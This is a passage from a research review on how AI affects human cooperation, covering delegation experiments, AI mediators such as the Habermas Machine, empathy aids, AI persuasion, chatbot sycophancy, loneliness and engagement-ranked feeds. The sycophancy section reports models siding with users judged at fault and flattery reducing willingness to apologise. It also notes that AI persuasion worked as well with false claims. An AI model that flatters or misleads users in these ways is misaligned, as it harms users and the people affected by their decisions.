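Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them than when they dealt with others directly. People who only stated in advance what they would do in every situation behaved just as fairly. The fairer behavior seems to have come from planning ahead, so it may not require an AI agent.

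Committing to a delegate also has drawbacks. Payoffs varied more among players who delegated, which suggests greater inequality. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) report in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* that people's programs were good but inexact. A small error matters when a group must reach a fixed target, because agents programmed to give 118 units in total can't add two more to reach 120. A theoretical study, *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024), nevertheless concludes that choosing the wrong delegate is better than making mistakes while playing directly.

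Most people who had delegated told Fernández Domingos and colleagues that they would rather play for themselves next time, though more of those who had set up their own agent were willing to delegate again. In the later experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants preferred to do the task themselves. People may therefore decline to delegate whether it would help the group or help them cheat.

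Delegates also get little credit from other people. In the mixed groups that missed the target, 80% of the human players (a sample of only 15) thought people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment treated a partner worse when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions. It made no significant difference whether the partner had chosen to delegate or ChatGPT had taken over at random, so people were apparently not punishing the choice to delegate.

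### How delegation can do both

Yasseri and colleagues compare the two delegation studies and conclude that delegating can encourage either prosocial or dishonest behaviour, depending on the conditions. The experiments suggest that people have to stick to a plan when they can't change the delegate once the game has started, and that they can profit from an act they would be ashamed to order when the delegate accepts a vague goal.

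In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people who set up their own agents had to commit in advance to how much the agent would contribute in each situation, much like the people who wrote rules for the die task. They could not turn a dial to "maximize profit" and leave the specifics to the agent.

The incentives also differed. Reporting a six pays whatever anyone else does, while contributing nothing in the target game can cost a player everything she has. People who planned ahead therefore had a selfish reason to choose a cooperative delegate, but no such reason to choose an honest one.

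Delegating to humans has similarly mixed effects. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people who chose a delegate to share money with a stranger tended to pick those who gave the least. But in a game where a group had to reach a target, delegation increased contributions. This suggests that the results depend more on the task and the terms of the delegation than on anything special about AI.

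Committing to a choice through a delegate does not always lead selfish people to cooperate. In a public goods game with no contribution target, a selfish person who plans ahead will still tell her delegate to contribute nothing, unless the players can also sign a conditional contract.

Researchers could test separately whether moral distance reduces contributions in the target game and whether commitment raises them. Some players would set a dial running from "reach the target" to "maximize my earnings", while others would state exact contributions. In half of the groups, players could change their instructions after every round. Contributions should be lower among players who use the dial if moral distance reduces them, and lower in groups that can change their instructions if commitment raises them.

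Fernández Domingos and colleagues give the example of a block of flats whose tenants share solar panels and batteries, with an AI agent managing each tenant's use. If the tenants fix in advance how much power each agent may draw on a cloudy day, the agents commit them to those limits, especially if the neighbours can see the limits. If each tenant instead tells her agent to keep her bills low, and can change its settings every evening, the agents may drain the battery even though no tenant intended it. Ordinary AI assistants are closer to the second arrangement, since they accept broad goals and their owners can change the instructions at any time.

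## Experiments in which AI mediates between people who disagree

The tenants who share a battery would have to agree on each household's limit before their agents could enforce it. An AI mediator could help them agree by collecting their views and looking for wording that everyone accepts. In experiments, AI has drafted statements that divided groups endorse and made political arguments more courteous. There is much less evidence that participants then cooperate.

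### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The members of a group never talk to each other. Like a human mediator who meets each side privately, the machine collects their views separately and proposes a joint statement.

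A typical group has five members and discusses a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the drafting and voting to produce several winners.
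5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the one that comes top.
6. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those.

The first model was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on their rankings. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs, gives each member equal weight, and stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. But it doesn't protect minorities, so any protection has to come from the drafts and the critiques. If three of five members would rank the same draft first, that draft wins however much the other two dislike it.

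### What the groups preferred

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues randomly picked one member of each of 75 groups, trained that person as a mediator and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length.

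The critiques helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have favoured the revised statement because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which one version of the machine received the critiques and another did not. Groups ranked the statements from the version that received the critiques higher.

Opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of the question, and this gap grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one person switching sides in every five discussions. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, but it did rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the method of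 private mediation probably accounts for much of the increase.

Dissenters influenced the wording of the statements more than they influenced other members' opinions. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. By the researchers' measure, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, and the revised ones gave them 36%. But the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

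Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. On five questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
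| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit didn't change. Mediation may therefore have the least effect on the most divisive questions, though one topic is weak evidence for that.

### Rewording an argument about guns

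AI can also help people who talk to each other directly. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early language model, which offered three alternatives to some of that person's messages before they were sent. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original, and accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

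Partners of people who saw at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. They also scored 2.5 points higher on what Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out. In conversations with at least four suggestions, the effect on reciprocity was about 6 points. The people who had the assistant didn't enjoy the conversation any more than usual, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners'.

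The assistant caused no additional change in anyone's views on gun policy, which the researchers welcomed because they wanted to improve conversations without pushing people towards a position. Reciprocity is closer to concern for others than endorsing a statement is, because it covers people whose views haven't changed. But the researchers asked only about attitudes, and they found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

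### Newer models and live discussion

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, did worse than Chinchilla when Tessler and colleagues gave it only instructions, without training it on people's rankings, so size alone didn't make a better mediator. The clear improvement in newer models is speed, which lets them join a live conversation.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 879 people, who divided a real donation of $7,200 among charities. Groups of three had five minutes to talk, and groups that agreed more had more say over the money. Facilitators running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room for an increase because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.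 All three models were also small, fast versions from 2025, well behind the best current ones.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", since the three people's shares of the conversation were as unequal as before. Some facilitators also wrote a lot. In one set of discussions, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words, while the three people together wrote 116.

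AI has done better at preparing people to talk. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video.

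Groups that had used the chatbot then argued better, with fuller reasons and more respect for counterarguments. The effect was fairly small. A randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The effect was largest where members disagreed. Chatbot users also reported more empathy for their opponents. But the AI model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards a style the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against those from a different model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

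Two other experiments gave groups a shared problem instead of a conflict. In Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 1,475 people had to choose the best city for a sporting event when each knew only some of the facts. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least active members. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a similar task, choosing the best candidate, and groups shared the most information about that candidate when the AI addressed the whole group. Such facilitation could help people who want the same thing and lack facts, but neither task gave anyone a reason to resist agreement.

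*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion take time that many people don't have. Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In 1,980 simulated discussions on topics from real citizens' assemblies, groups of five AI agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups. Discussion usually brings people's views closer together, but it moved the agents' views further apart. Assigning the agents different personas did not make them behave like people. A person who sends a representative also never hears the other side, and hearing it is much of the reason for holding a discussion.

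### Peacebuilders and councils

In the hardest real-world test so far, conducted during a war, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, as reported in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues and then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. Software selected statements with support on every side, partly by scoring each one on its approval in the group that liked it least. A GPT-4 model condensed these into a few clear statements, which human experts reviewed before participants took a final vote.

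Each of the ten final statements won at least 84% support on every side. That is impressive a few months after October 7, but everyone involved already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study, with no comparison group. Half of the statements addressed world leaders, and agreeing on what someone else should do is easier than agreeing to give something up. The United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the same platform since 2020, including some during ceasefire talks in Libya.

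The British think tank Demos is running Waves, a €1 million trial of AI-supported deliberation in local government. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden joined the first phase, which was about care for adults who need support. mySociety's *Waves trialling a new AI powered digital deliberation process* explains that the trial then moves to South Staffordshire, where the council is preparing its next local plan.

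High turnout would not make the council act. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, says that over three decades, excellent deliberations have often produced thoughtful recommendations that "quietly go nowhere". AI makes recommendations easier to produce, which doesn't help if the difficulty is getting officials to adopt them. Turnout may also be uneven. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, reports that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. If people who distrust AI stay away, a statement that everyone present endorses may not represent the town.

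### Agreeing without understanding

People can endorse the same statement for unrelated reasons, or because it is vague. Flechtner recommends a measure that separates agreement from shared reasoning. Participants rate a list of arguments and rank a list of policies, and researchers calculate how closely each pair of people match on the arguments and on the policies, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For a single pair, the score is

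1 − 2 × (the gap between the two matches).

Suppose two neighbours weigh the arguments about a new road and rank the options in opposite ways, with a match of −0.8 on both. Their disagreement about the road follows from their disagreement about the arguments, so the gap between the two figures is zero and they score 1, the maximum. Two other neighbours rank the options almost identically (0.9) but barely agree on the arguments (0.1). They score −0.6, although a mediator would count them as a success. Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement and opinions, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

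Some critics think mediation should not aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Researchers behind the machine reply in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that common ground can include a clear account of what a group disagrees about, which members can then vote on or negotiate over. They see the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject.

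The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. The 2026 paper accepts that private mediation may do little to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy may fail in practice without them, but adds that people may speak more frankly in private and that large groups can't all meet. For 1,000 residents, it proposes finding common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten, then within clusters of tables, then across clusters. But a minority spread evenly across the town would be outnumbered at every table, and if the first statements left out its view, the later rounds would have nothing to restore it from.

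### Who runs the mediator

Parisi and colleagues found that a facilitator can change a group's decision without anyone intending it. Groups with one type of AI facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than groups without a facilitator. The AI tended to repeat the budget splits people proposed, which made unusual proposals seem more acceptable. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

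Tessler and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their citizens' assembly and found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction opinions moved. Their estimate suggested some influence, though, and was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. They had also tried to build a fair system, but an operator who wanted a particular result could choose the questions, training data or voting rule to get it. Participants would see only a reasonable-sounding paragraph.

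The 2026 paper suggests showing people how the machine predicts they will vote, so that they can correct it. That would expose some errors, but not a biased choice of question. The paper leaves open who should train and run such a system, and whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. The method relies on people writing what they believe, and someone with money at stake may not.

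### From agreement to cooperation

In the factory example, a mediator could probably get the owner and all 10,000 residents to endorse a statement supporting both jobs and clean air, but they would still have to decide whether the factory stops polluting and who bears the cost. In the experiments, people who debated the voting age gave up nothing by agreeing, and even the charity groups were dividing someone else's money.

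Tessler, Li, Parisi and their respective colleagues stopped measuring when the session ended, and Argyle and colleagues' later survey asked about attitudes. None of the four teams tested whether people who had found common ground went on to give up time or money for each other.

Mediation might help more in some of the games from earlier experiments than in others. In the standard public goods game, all four players can endorse the statement that everyone should contribute. That might reassure conditional cooperators for a few rounds, but each player would still earn more by free riding. In the flood game, if five players agree to give 6 tokens each, they have a selfish reason to keep their word, so it might be enough for a mediator to settle how much each should give. Researchers could test whether agreements hold only when players can't earn more by breaking them by having groups play both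 games for their own money after a mediated discussion.

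## Chatbots and people's concern for others

The AI mediators worked with people for about an hour at a time, on questions that researchers had chosen. Most people use AI on their own, day after day, to get work done or ask for advice. This regular use could change how much they notice and care about the people around them. Researchers have rarely measured that concern directly. Instead, they have looked at kind words, donations, apologies and time spent with other people, all of which can change without anyone caring more or less.

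### Help with writing a kind reply

On TalkLife, an online support platform, people write about their mental health problems and other users reply. Many who reply want to help but struggle to find the words. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested HAILEY, a program that suggests changes to draft replies. If someone answers a post about a stressful job with "Don't worry!", HAILEY might suggest "It must be a real struggle!" instead. The writer can accept the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

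In the trial, 300 TalkLife users had a short lesson on empathy and then each wrote replies to ten posts, some with HAILEY and some without. Other users compared the replies and found those written with HAILEY more empathic 47% of the time, those written without it more empathic 37% of the time, and the rest tied. An automatic score for expressed empathy, which runs from 0 to 6, averaged 1.77 with HAILEY, 20% higher than the 1.48 without it. But that score came from another AI model, which might give higher scores to the kind of sentence HAILEY suggests, so the human comparison is better evidence.

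People who said they found such replies hard to write gained the most. Their average score was 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, compared with 1.60 and 1.79 for everyone else. HAILEY therefore nearly closed the gap between the groups, whereas under Toyama's law of amplification the more able writers would gain the most. Toyama could fairly reply that everyone in the trial already meant well. Participants were also not asked whether they had struggled until after the task, so using HAILEY may have affected their answers.

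HAILEY changed what people wrote, but there is no evidence that it changed how much they cared. The trial used old posts outside TalkLife, so no one in distress received the replies. Sharma and colleagues also didn't test whether people kept writing well once they no longer had HAILEY. It may still help people keep giving support. Replies became less empathic over the half-hour session, perhaps because writing them is tiring, and about 70% of participants said they felt more confident about giving support afterwards.

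### Persuading people to give

AI can also get people to give money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The 2,888 participants each had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after a text chat of about ten minutes. For comparison, some chatted about an unrelated subject.

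People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the comparison group, while people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, an increase over three times as large. Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. The text format probably favoured Claude, since AI can write long messages almost instantly. In a related experiment on political opinions, the AI's advantage over expert debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

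The extra generosity didn't last. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect of either kind of conversation. They might have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that Claude prompted a single act and did not create a lasting concern for children in need. A related study of 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found that AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on what people did were not correlated with its effects on what they thought.

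A child who gets medicine benefits whatever the donor's motive. But Claude's skill at persuasion would work for bad causes too. In the experiments on political opinions, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. If every charity used such a system, charities might mostly take donations from each other. An experiment with one charity and a £1 windfall can't show whether total giving would rise.

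### Flattery and making amends

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It is relevant to people's concern for others because people now ask AI about their quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had sought relationship advice from AI.

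Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes an example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

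The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much flattery changed these ratings compared with criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

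| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. This may be why they reduced people's willingness to make amends, though the researchers did not test this directly.

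The main weakness of these experiments is that they lacked a comparison group that received neutral advice or no advice. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Eight rounds of such criticism could make someone more apologetic than she would have been on her own. The 0.49-point difference in the live chat could therefore come from flattery, criticism or both. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

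In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including the dictator game and a public goods game. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding, while a comparison group decided without one. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than they did without AI. A more flattering version of the AI weakened this effect but didn't reverse it.

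Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful from the AI and allowed for its flattery. Their results make it less likely that ordinary AI advice pushes people to extremes, including in moral decisions. But the results don't show that AI made people kinder, because generous and selfish people also become more alike if the generous ones give less. People may also find it easier to allow for flattery when they are dividing $3 with a stranger than when they have hurt a friend.

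Repeated flattery from chatbots may affect relationships more widely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants. By the end of the three-week study, users of flattering AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, perhaps because a friend who sometimes disagrees seems like hard work compared with a chatbot that rarely does.

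### Whether newer models flatter less

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, the newest of which was GPT-5. Conlon and Schwardmann later sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model flattered about as much as the chatbot in their experiment, and they found no significant trend over time. So there is little reason to think that models in 2026 flatter less overall, although these messages were about economic decisions, not personal conflicts.

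Comparisons between models depend heavily on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of whether models give in to users on matters of fact, but the least on a test of whether they validate users' feelings and behaviour. The paper adds that companies often tune their consumer apps for warmth. Researchers who test a model through its developer interface may therefore underestimate how much it flatters ordinary users.

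### Why users' approval rewards flattery

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and said they were more likely to use the flattering AI again. Developers use ratings like these as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a model can learn to flatter even if nobody wants it to.

Suppose a man misses his sister's birthday dinner and asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting. The chatbot could tell him that she is, or suggest that he call her and apologise. If he and other users tend to prefer the first answer, training makes answers like it more common. The sister bears much of the harm but never rates the answer, so her hurt is an externality, like smoke from a factory. Her brother may not notice the harm either, since he can't know how the call would have gone.

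Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem of chatbot flattery, because flattery attracts users. Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic, because their participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. OpenAI also withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after a public backlash against its flattery.

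These results are compatible if people like some flattery but dislike too much of it. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with outright criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount with a larger one. Most participants in the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred flattering AI because it made them feel understood, even though they didn't think its advice was better. Competition for users may therefore keep flattery near its present level, which would protect users from more extreme flattery but do little to help the sister.

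Developers could change the reward used to train chatbots, such as by asking raters how an answer would affect the people it mentions. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring sycophancy tests before a model is released. An AI with the prosocial drives that Forethought proposes might, without being asked, raise the point of view of someone the user mentions, such as a sister, but some users would probably switch to a chatbot that didn't.

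### Loneliness and time with other people

Chatbots could also affect concern for others by changing how much time people spend together. In the best-known trial, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025).

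None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, but this is only a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

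A smaller trial did include people who didn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with Replika, an AI companion app, and others to play word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people took part for 21 days, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

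*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and the paper links this to less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The study also wasn't randomised, so an event such as a friend moving away could have led people to see others less and rely more on a companion.

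The strongest evidence that AI use reduces human contact comes from an experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to block participants' access to AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact with others. People in that group didn't work noticeably more or less.

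The effect on loneliness was small. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, although people had gone back to using AI. There was no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

These results warrant caution. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. About a fifth of those who completed the two weeks had used AI anyway.

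Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests that people would otherwise make of each other. During the break from AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues, though only about 8% of the two-week group explicitly described turning to people instead. If AI displaces human contact, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from the break, but they did not. People who had used ChatGPT for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking others.

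Small requests matter for cooperation as well as loneliness. Asking a colleague for help gives them a chance to be useful, and the person who asks may feel they owe a favour in return. Asking a chatbot instead removes that chance and creates no such obligation, much as the steering software in the driving experiment removed drivers' chances to give way to each other. But Zhao and colleagues measured contact and loneliness, not whether people became more helpful.

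### What people expect

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected AI to improve it, as Tangermann reports in *New Poll Finds That Americans Loathe AI*.

These survey answers are weak evidence about what AI will do. Respondents had to predict changes across a whole society, which they can't observe from their own lives, and their answers may reflect news coverage or a general dislike of AI. Someone could also find it harder to make friends without caring any less about other people.

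Even specialists can be wrong about such effects. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their experiment, and 82% expected AI advice to push people's choices further apart, but it brought them closer together. Pessimism can do harm even if it is mistaken. In the experiment by Atella-Suri and Kube, people contributed less to a shared pot when they knew that others might be using AI.

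## Social media feeds and pricing software in use

Chatbots that learn from users' ratings can learn to flatter. Social media companies have spent much longer training their systems on people's reactions to decide which posts each user sees. Many sellers also use software to set prices. Billions of people have dealt with one or both kinds of AI for years, often without noticing, so researchers can study their effects outside the laboratory.

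### How a feed chooses posts

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to react to them. Twitter, now X, published its formula in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the system predicts the probability of each action, such as a like or a reply, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed.

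Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friendly post about a local election has a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. A post insulting the other party's voters has a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43. The insult ranks higher because an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one, and this can happen without anyone at the company wanting people to quarrel.

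X still scores posts with a weighted combination of predicted reactions, as xAI's *x-algorithm* shows. The code X released in January 2026 relies on a model derived from the language model Grok instead of features that engineers chose by hand, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

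The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and the political tweets among them were much angrier (0.75). After reading the selected tweets, users felt worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly higher overall when asked whether they wanted to see more like them, but they rated the political ones lower. Twitter's tests had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. People therefore seem to react to political posts they would rather not see.

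Milli and colleagues simulated an obvious remedy, ranking posts by what users say they want. The feed became calmer, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Such a feed may be more pleasant without making anyone more considerate. The simulation did better when it broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, though it had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

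The study covers only February 2023, but newer evidence is consistent with it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's main feed amplified toxic content by 39% and polarizing content by 32%, compared with the chronological feed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether posts expressing partisan animosity change how people feel about their political opponents. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four.

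For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and inserted extra ones into others'. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. The 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues gives these results:

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | Anger while using the feed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 | −5.1 |
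| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are rough, and moving posts down could plausibly have increased warmth by anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points. The change in anger had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. But about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

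A longer test on more platforms found a smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. Of their 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds and the rest received one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
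- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- A fifth added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

Together, the five feeds reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less hostile than one with a normal feed about 51% of the time. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own party.

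Participants' trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. This is some evidence of a more cooperative attitude, but Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

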